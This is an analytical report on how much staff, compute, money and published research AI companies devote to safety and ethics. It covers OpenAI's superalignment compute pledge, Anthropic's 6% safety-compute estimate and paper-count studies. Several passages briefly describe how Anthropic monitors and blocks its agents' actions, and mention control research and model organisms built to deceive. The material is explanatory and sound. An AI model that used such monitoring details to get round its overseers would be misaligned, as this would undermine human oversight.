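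OpenAI's expansion plans would reduce the share of its staff who work on safety unless safety staff grew as quickly as the rest of the company. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI meant to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, mainly by hiring for product development, engineering, research and sales. At that size, it would need about 355 safety staff to keep the share that 200 people represented in March. Some of the new research hires may well work on safety, but Intelligibberish found no mention of safety among the plan's main priorities.

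### The wider safety field

An unofficial estimate from September 2025 put the whole field of AI safety, including companies, charities, universities and government bodies, at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Of these, 600 worked on technical safety research and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents.

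The newer estimate lists 68 active technical safety organisations with 620 full-time equivalents and 45 non-technical ones with 489. The organisations were found with an AI research tool, and the staff numbers are estimates based on their websites. For large companies, where many employees have nothing to do with safety, the number of full-time safety researchers was estimated from research agendas and publications.

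This produced far lower figures for the companies than Olson's.

| | Field estimate, September 2025 | Olson's count, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 80 | about 170 |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| All four | 105 | about 373 |

The two counts are six months apart, but OpenAI's safety staff probably didn't grow eightfold in that time. The field estimate mainly covers teams that work full-time on technical safety research, plus ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Olson's figure presumably includes more kinds of jobs. Publications are also a weak basis for counting staff, because people who test a model before launch or build its misuse filters may rarely publish.

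One reader was surprised by how few safety researchers the estimate listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author agreed that the figures could be too low, since both companies had grown quickly, and said that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Anthropic's entry covers only technical research, so it leaves out policy staff. The estimate lists five people on Meta's new safety team.

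Other readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with ten people, put its technical staff at about 18. He also thought the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that, and suggested describing the total as the number of people at AI safety organisations. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from highly advanced AI. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40.

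The omissions probably outweigh the double counting, as the first of these readers expected, so 1,100 is better treated as a low estimate than a middle one. Replacing the figures for the four companies with Olson's would raise the total to almost 1,400 and the companies' share of the field from about 9% to 27%. With either set of figures, most people who work on AI safety are outside the companies that build the most capable models, and they usually have less access to those models than the companies' own staff.

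The field has grown much more slowly than the companies. Its technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, though the increase may partly reflect a more thorough search for organisations. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and Anthropic had 85 at the start of that year. By March 2026 OpenAI was about twelve times as large, and by September Anthropic was more than sixty times as large. Much of this growth was in sales and other work that is neither safety nor capability research, so it doesn't measure the growth of capability research. But unless research has become a very small part of these companies, they have added researchers much faster than the field as a whole has added technical safety staff.

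### Ethics staff

Ethics staff are harder to count than safety staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had one dedicated ethicist, compared with about 200 safety staff by Olson's estimate. But the company tested ChatGPT Agent for fairness, so other employees must do some ethics work under different job titles.

Anthropic has a Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people, and lists it separately from its Alignment team. In late 2026 its website showed 25 posts from Societal Impacts, 51 from Alignment, 35 from Interpretability and 38 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's most advanced models can do. These figures show that Anthropic treats effects on society as a separate research subject. They are a poor substitute for staff numbers, because a post may be a week's work for one person or a year's work for twenty, and the teams were not all founded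 at the same time.

The field estimate mixes safety and ethics staff. Its non-technical list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, which both mostly study effects that AI already has on people. The list leaves out many university programmes in responsible AI, which one reader thought might belong there. Subtracting safety staff from the total therefore doesn't give the number of ethics staff, and a rise in non-technical safety work could partly be a rise in ethics work.

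Counts of dedicated staff also miss volunteers like those Rakova and colleagues interviewed. If a company gave such volunteers full-time ethics jobs, its count of ethics staff would rise from zero, even though they had already been doing some of the work.

Companies could clear up much of this confusion by publishing the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on safety, ethics and capability research, along with their total research staff and total employees. They would have to explain how they classified people with mixed roles and use the same rules each year. This would be easier than accounting for every computing job run on their chips, because payroll and team records already contain most of the information.

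### How wrong the counts would have to be

These sources' figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of eight, but all the sources show that safety staff are a small minority at frontier developers. Safety staff would make up a tenth of all employees at the four companies only if there were about 1,100 of them, which would mean Olson missed two out of every three.

Part-time work could in principle fill that gap. If the other 10,600 or so employees spent an average of 7% of their time on safety, or a little under three hours of a 40-hour week, they would add the missing 730 full-time equivalents. That is plausible for engineers who build safeguards but not for most salespeople or accountants, so the engineers and researchers would have to do far more than the average. A strict count of safety work might also exclude some of the 373.

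The evidence is weaker on whether safety's share of research staff is large or small, because these counts do not include the total number of researchers. If 30% of the four companies' employees are researchers, Olson's figure means that at most about one researcher in nine works on safety. To reach one in three, the companies would have to hire about 1,090 more safety researchers and nobody else, or more if some of the 373 safety staff are not researchers.

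It is also unclear whether that share is rising. Olson's estimate covers a single month, and the job postings show a shift towards sales but don't separate safety from other research. Headcount also wouldn't show the loss of experience if a company replaced senior safety researchers with new recruits. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left by August 2024.

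## How much compute and money safety work receives

A company can employ many safety researchers but give them little of the compute they need to study large models. There is little public data on how much they get. The best-known sources are a promise OpenAI made in 2023, leaks about how far the company kept it, and an estimate Anthropic published in September 2026.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's job was to find ways to control AI more intelligent than all humans combined, which OpenAI said it did not know how to do.

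Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

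In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said that a shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

This account comes from one side of a dispute. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. However, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said much the same under his own name after he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

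The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to secure compute for it. If so, the team's compute depended more on one person's influence than on OpenAI's public promise, which fits the view that safety and ethics teams are weak because of how companies make decisions.

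The refused requests are also evidence against applying the low-compute argument too widely. The team used few chips but kept asking for more, so its low usage didn't mean that its research needed little compute. Its need may have been unusually large, because experiments on controlling very capable models involve training and running such models.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

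These readings are very different because OpenAI was growing so fast. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 1 unit a year, and the amount the company uses triples every year. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing at roughly that rate, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Over four years the company would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 40 units |
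|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute each year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute each year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

People who heard that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to safety probably had the first row in mind, but that reading is wrong because the promise covered only compute "secured to date." Under the 5% reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team one fortieth as much compute as in the first row, and by the fourth year the team would have had less than 0.2% of the company's compute. The real growth rate may have differed from this illustration, but any fast growth has a similar effect. "Secured" is also vague,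 since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The pledge was still large for its time. Even 5% of the 2023 compute would have been a lot for a team of about 25 people in its first year. But the pledge was a share of one year's compute, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew.

Critics now often say that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That figure comes from a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed with Kate Klonick of Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team's share was only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The similar figures in Kahn's article are instead a source's example of how the company might have spread the promised computing power over four years.

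In the table's first year, 1–2% of OpenAI's compute is 0.01 to 0.02 units. That is at most a tenth of what the team would have received under the first two readings, and less than half of the amount at 5% a year. OpenAI was on schedule only under the last reading, which depends on a very large increase in the fourth year, but it closed the team before the first year was over.

If the 1–2% is a share of chips, it overstates the share of computing power, because older chips do less work. For example, if a team has 2 of a company's 100 chips and each of the other 98 is three times as fast, the team has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power.

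Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company could keep a safety pledge much more easily if it counted safety-adjacent work.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, a measure of actual use rather than a pledge. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company released the estimate days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic also published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. It chose to measure compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

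Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The figure excludes all work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, the models that check for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also warned that the percentage does not directly measure its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

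The first two omissions could be large. Anthropic has a system that checks the actions its AI agents are about to take and can block them. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so most urgent. Checking on that scale takes compute, whether or not Anthropic groups it with the classifiers. If the uncounted safeguards used as much compute as safety research, as they do in Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, safety would have 12 units out of 106, or about 11%.

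The caveat that some safety research needs little compute is plausible but harder to test. Olson's staff estimate implies that at most about one in nine researchers at the four companies together worked on safety, if 30% of the companies' employees are researchers. If that share held at Anthropic, each of its other researchers would use about twice as much compute as each safety researcher. That gap could easily arise because safety work needs less compute, but it could also arise because managers turn down requests for compute, as OpenAI's did.

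Research may also become more expensive for everyone. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Six months of growth at that rate would multiply it by 64. A safety researcher who mostly reads transcripts needs few chips, but would need many more to have a hundred agents read them.

The few enormous models that a frontier developer trains may explain little of why the 6% is so small. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. If Anthropic's spending followed the same pattern, leaving out the final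 runs would raise the safety share only from 6% to 6.6%, and safety research would be competing for compute mostly with other research.

That comparison uses a yearly average, though, while Anthropic's estimate covers about a week. If a safety team steadily uses 6 units of compute while the company's total rises from 100 to 150 units for a big training run, the safety share drops from 6% to 4% with no change in safety work. A single week also can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

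Anthropic classified the work itself and describes its measurements as prototypes. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like this one, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. It also expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. For now, the 6% is good evidence that narrow safety research uses a small part of Anthropic's research compute, but weak evidence about the company's total effort on safety.

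### Turning the share into dollars

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. The week that Anthropic measured falls in that quarter, so the two figures can reasonably be combined, but this requires assuming how much of the money went to research and training. If half did, R&D compute cost about $5 billion, and 6% of that is about $300 million.

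| Assumed R&D share of the $10 billion | R&D compute | Safety research at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | $180 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $300 million |
| 73% | $7.3 billion | about $440 million |

The last row uses Gan's estimate of the share of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year that did not go to serving paying customers. That figure is close to an upper limit because some of that compute served free users. All three results also assume that the week in July was typical and that a dollar buys as much compute for safety research as for anything else.

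Denain and Wu assume that a type of Nvidia chip that is no longer the newest rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2.00 an hour, $300 million pays for 150 million chip-hours, or about 68,000 chips running continuously for the quarter.

People can use the same estimate to praise or criticise Anthropic. If the middle row is right, the company spent about 70% as much on compute for safety research in three months of 2026 as it spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in 2023, which was $433 million. But other R&D compute would have cost about $4.7 billion in the same three months. Anthropic would have had to spend about $1.7 billion on safety to reach a third of R&D compute, roughly the share Bengio and Hinton's group wanted for safety and ethics.

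Whether the absolute amount of safety spending or its share of the total matters more depends on how the cost of keeping AI safe changes as models improve. Some safety work, such as writing test questions about dangerous pathogens, costs about the same for any model. The absolute amount matters more for this work, and Anthropic can now afford far more of it. Other work gets more expensive as models grow and do more. Researchers who want to see how training changes a model's behaviour may have to train one of similar size, and a monitor has to read more when agents do more. If most of the important problems are of this kind, safety spending has to grow about as fast as other spending to keep up.

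Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If safety research kept a constant 6% share, spending on it would also grow fourfold each year, and so would the dollar gap between safety research and the rest of compute spending.

Comparing percentages across companies can mislead because their compute budgets differ so much. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would have $500 million for the year. Anthropic's $300 million a quarter comes to $1.2 billion a year, which OpenAI could match with 2.4% of its total compute. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute in a year. If they gave safety the same 6% share as Anthropic, it would get about $8.5 million at MiniMax and $13 million at Z.ai.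 Developers of that size might still be unable to afford some of the tests Anthropic can run.

Compute is only part of the cost of safety work. If Anthropic had 200 safety staff who cost $1 million a year each, they would cost $200 million in total, a sixth of the estimated cost of compute. Both numbers are guesses, but based on them, compute could be the larger expense even in a field that supposedly needs little of it.

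Ethics work, by contrast, probably depends more on people's time than on compute. The refund agent in the earlier example needed a test on 950 calls from each of two groups of callers. If each call used 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and a million tokens cost $5, running all 1,900 calls would cost $190. But people would also have to decide which callers deserved a refund, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes a call. If an ethics team had nobody to make those judgments, giving it ten times as much compute would make little difference. Anthropic's percentage for safety research therefore doesn't show how well the company supports ethics work.

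### What company accounts show

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, which have become one of the best sources on AI spending. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu hoped that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would provide similar data when they went public.

Such documents need not show what a company spends on safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not to divide them between safety and capabilities. A share prospectus like Anthropic's can therefore be detailed about compute without disclosing how much is spent on safety. Safety spending is also likely to be spread over several lines of the accounts, so an investor couldn't work it out from the total on each line. Salaries and experiments belong under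 research and development, but the cost of running a classifier on customers' requests may fall under the cost of serving those customers, and the cost of the lawyers who write the usage policy may fall under administration.

Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a total for themselves. Denain and Wu estimated what final training runs cost from the amount of calculation that went into each model:

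cost = operations ÷ (operations per second at full speed × share of full speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second but manage only a quarter of that in practice. Multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, each chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so training takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2.00 per chip-hour, the training costs about $6.7 million.

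The result is uncertain because chips can run at about 15% to 35% of full speed in the main stage of training, and prices also vary. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. For one MiniMax video model, whose training compute they also had to estimate, the likely cost ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

This method works for released models because their developers often publish enough about size and training data for others to estimate the number of operations. Much less information is available about safety research. A paper on detecting deception may report the final experiment and omit dozens of failed ones, and a company may never publish a dangerous-capability test at all. Subtracting the final training runs from total R&D compute doesn't isolate safety research either, because the remainder also includes a much larger amount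 of capability research. If companies reported the chip-hours used for each safety project, anyone could convert them into money with the second half of the formula.

Total compute is even harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because they are parts of much larger businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, customers who rent them and its other AI products. Outsiders also don't know how much of Meta's compute goes to its AI laboratory. If DeepMind announced that safety research used 6% of its compute, that could mean the equivalent of anywhere from 60,000 to 150,000 H100s.

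Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, as Denain and Wu note. Public information about OpenAI's safety compute comes largely from a pledge and from former insiders, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's estimate. The New Yorker's 1–2% describes OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023 and 2024, and the company had other safety researchers outside that team. Anthropic's 6% covers safety research across the company in 2026. The two numbers therefore do not show that Anthropic is three to six times as committed to safety.

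### Ratios of 10,000 to 1

Frontier developers cannot be spending 10,000 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety, a ratio given by some websites that collect estimates. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies. At only $500,000 a year each, they would cost about $187 million a year, and the companies would have to spend $1.9 trillion a year on capabilities to reach that ratio. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and OpenAI's commitment for the year was about $50 billion. Anthropic's other R&D uses about 16 times as much compute as its narrow safety research.

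Comparing unlike kinds of spending can easily produce a ratio in the thousands. For example, if companies spend $400 billion building data centres and charities give $40 million to safety research, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. But many of those data centres serve customers or run software unrelated to frontier AI, and the charities' grants exclude what companies spend on safety themselves. Such a ratio may help describe charitable funding, but it doesn't show how a company divides its budget.

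More modest estimates can have similar faults. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on one such website, puts safety and alignment at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400–700 million a year, and at 1–3% for its competitors. Its table lists safety separately from compute and talent, but safety research consists mostly of those two, so a safety researcher's salary could belong in either the safety row or the talent row. The table is also badly out of date. It puts a full year of compute and infrastructure at $4.2–7 billion, less than Epoch AI's figure for a single quarter of 2026.

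The page's 5–8% and Anthropic's 6% are shares of different totals, so the first doesn't confirm the second. If half of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training, 6% of R&D compute is 3% of all its compute. Safety work's share of the company's total costs would also depend on salaries and other expenses.

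## What companies publish on safety and ethics

Anyone can count published papers, so several researchers have used these counts to estimate how much AI companies work on safety and ethics. But the counts include only work that a company chose to release, and a company's reasons for releasing research differ for safety, ethics and capability work.

### Safety's share of company papers

The largest of these counts comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about models that produce text, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the researchers added work from Anthropic's and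 OpenAI's websites. They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", and had a language model decide which matches concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers.

AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, the companies had 255 papers on safety and reliability and 1,272 on other subjects, while the universities had 438 on safety and reliability and 3,140 on other subjects. Safety and reliability therefore made up about 17% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

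An appendix to the same study appears to mislabel 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers as "all generative AI". The study's main table gives totals of 1,527 and 3,578, which equal the appendix figures plus the safety papers. Using the appendix figures as totals gives safety shares of 20% for companies and 14% for universities.

The adjustment divides credit fairly between institutions, but it does not measure effort, since a paper by 100 Google employees counts the same as a paper by one. Google and Microsoft wrote 88% of the company papers, so the 17% is weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had only 64 and 62 papers on all subjects.

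The category also includes work that the field doesn't usually count as safety research, such as "performance benchmarking". A new test of how well models reason, for example, may do more for capabilities than for safety.

Counting citations instead of papers makes the companies look more important. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. But these totals can depend heavily on one paper. The data omit about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on using human feedback to make models follow instructions. All of OpenAI's other work in the data had fewer than 18,000 combined. Including that paper would make OpenAI look much more influential in safety research, but only if training models with human feedback counts as safety work.

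### Little research on products in use

Company safety papers concentrate on alignment and testing, and output on both has grown quickly. Most of this work concerns models before release. Strauss and colleagues used language models to sort the testing papers and found that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The proportion was similar for universities.

The study found almost no company research on the safety of AI agents, but that gap may have narrowed. The data end in March 2025, soon after companies began rushing to release agents, and Anthropic has since published figures on how well it oversees its own agents.

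Strauss and colleagues looked for research on products in use by searching all the generative AI papers for terms linked to risky uses and known harms. They found such terms in 67 of the company papers (4%) and 217 of the university papers (6%).

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
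| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. Companies published almost as many as universities on accuracy. They have a commercial reason to study accuracy because customers dislike chatbots that make things up, but a company that finds its chatbot spreads misinformation may face bad publicity or a lawsuit. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

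These numbers are rough because they depend on keywords. A paper about using a model to read company reports would match "financial" but have nothing to do with safety, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research. The search would also miss a study of real users if it contained none of the keywords. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. These contain much of what companies report about particular products.

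University researchers would struggle to fill the gap, because they cannot see how people use a commercial product. The company has the conversations, error logs and reports of harm, all of which could be used against it in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose that companies give approved researchers access to privacy-protected logs, with some legal protection for both sides.

### Which safety problems companies wrote about

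Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked more closely at safety research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at the company. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, which excluded most ethics research. They assigned each of the 80 papers to a single category.

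| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or goals | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| "Model organisms", simple models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 |
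| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control, meaning ways to limit the harm that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The first four subjects account for 86% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback improves all three by making chatbots less likely to insult people or help with crimes, and much more helpful to customers.

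Companies have weak incentives to study model organisms, which are models deliberately built with a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it. Building one may alarm the public and give legislators a reason to regulate. It may also increase the company's legal liability, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its products could go wrong. Companies also have weak incentives to study interactions between AI systems, because when systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is at fault, and each therefore has less reason to prevent it.

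Companies invest in dangerous-capability tests partly because regulators ask for them. But a company that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and charities should fund such tests regardless of how much companies spend on them. Having companies hire outside testers would only partly solve the problem, since they might prefer testers with easier tests.

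Business incentives explain interpretability research less well. Most customers never notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it was the second-largest category. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may matter more than ordinary business incentives. If so, a change of leadership could affect interpretability more than research with direct commercial benefits.

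Delaney and colleagues' 2024 account is now partly out of date. They expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising, and Anthropic now runs a system that can block its agents' actions. The researchers were more pessimistic about companies taking up work on model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems.

Delaney and colleagues' method also missed some research. Papers on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, did not meet the search criteria. An earlier version of the study left out other relevant papers because of a bug in the code. Since the researchers did not count capability papers, their figures describe priorities within safety research, not how much of it the companies do.

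### Ethics research

The broadest study of companies' ethics research is *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024). Ahmed and colleagues used more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations to measure how much companies study the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Of 519 firms, 34.5% had published any such research.

Leading AI firms published much less on responsible AI than on conventional AI, and less than leading universities did. They also covered a narrower range of topics. Company patents rarely cited responsible AI research, which suggests that product developers make little use of it. Patents are an imperfect guide, though, because a company can adopt a fairness test without patenting anything.

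The data on papers end in 2022 and cover only peer-reviewed articles, so they leave out the blog posts and preprints in which frontier developers publish much of their work. The 34.5% figure is also generous in one respect, because a firm with one ethics paper and 1,000 others counts the same as a firm that publishes mainly on ethics.

Strauss and colleagues also found, in later data, that companies had lost interest in ethics and bias, which had become mainly a subject for universities. They argue that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be corrected in training, instead of measuring how the model's mistakes affect different groups of people. For example, a developer could train the refund agent to be polite and even-handed with every caller and still not know whether it wrongly refuses callers with strong accents more often than others.

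However, the study put each paper in only one category, so a paper on bias could appear under alignment or testing. It also left out system cards, so it may have missed some ethics work, such as the fairness tests OpenAI reported for its o1 model in December 2024.

Companies also publish little about how their own ethics staff work. Outsiders did most of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Only about a fifth had an author from industry, while 87% had one from a university.

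### Anthropic's falling share

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) examined whether companies' publications match their reputations. Finke used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke then used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Items counted as safety research if their safety probability rounded up to one, and Finke fitted a trend for each company.

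The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging by recent publications alone might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are too limited to rank the companies with confidence. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year, so reclassifying two posts in a typical year would change that year's share by about 12 percentage points. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. The items counted also differ, because DeepMind lists ordinary papers while OpenAI and Anthropic select what goes on their blogs.

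A reader pointed out a more serious problem with Finke's analysis, which had missed the many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog. Suppose Anthropic published 20 posts on its main site in a year, 8 of them on safety, and 10 more safety posts on the alignment blog. The safety share would be 40% counting only the main site, but 60% counting both. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to the alignment blog over time, the measured share could fall even if the amount of safety research did not. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

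Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may be publishing more. When a company starts writing about its coding tools, safety becomes a smaller share of what it publishes, even if its safety teams publish as much as before.

Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of research in biology and other sciences, which makes its safety share look small. The reader also argued that no one can answer Finke's question from publications, because the relevant figure is the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of that work. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier developers rarely share it.

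### How secrecy raises the published share

If a company publishes less of its capability research, safety makes up a larger share of its publications. Suppose a company carries out 100 research projects a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects every year but fewer and fewer of the capability projects, safety's share of its publications grows, even though safety is still only 10% of its research projects.

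| Capability projects published | All papers | Safety share of papers | Safety share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 80 | 10% | 10% |
| 45 | 53 | 15% | 10% |
| 18 | 26 | 31% | 10% |
| 4 | 12 | 67% | 10% |

The company in the last row appears to be mainly a safety organisation, though its staff do the same work as in the first row. Safety's share of published papers can also rise while safety research shrinks. If the company cut its safety projects from 10 to 5 and published 4 of them alongside 18 capability papers, the share would be 18%, up from 10% in the first row.

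The size of the distortion depends on how much more readily a company publishes one kind of work than the other:

published safety ÷ published capability = (actual safety ÷ actual capability) × (share of safety published ÷ share of capability published)

In the data from Strauss and colleagues, companies published about one safety or reliability paper for every five others, so safety made up about 17% of published papers. If the companies were twice as likely to publish safety research as other research, safety would be about 9% of the research they did. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 4%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual multiple, and it probably differs between companies and from year to year.

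Companies also have reasons to hide safety and ethics research, which lowers the published share. A paper on how to defend a model may help attackers get past the defence, so Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research in particular to stay unpublished. A fairness test that finds discrimination could become evidence in a lawsuit. If companies withhold research more to avoid embarrassment than to protect it from competitors, published papers will understate ethics work more than capability research.

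Secrecy about capabilities cannot explain the fall Finke found in safety's share of Anthropic's publications, because withholding capability research would have raised that share. The missing blog, the growth in product posts, or a real decline in the share of work devoted to safety could explain it.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has made it harder for its researchers to publish, in order to protect Google's competitive position. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google's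 DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

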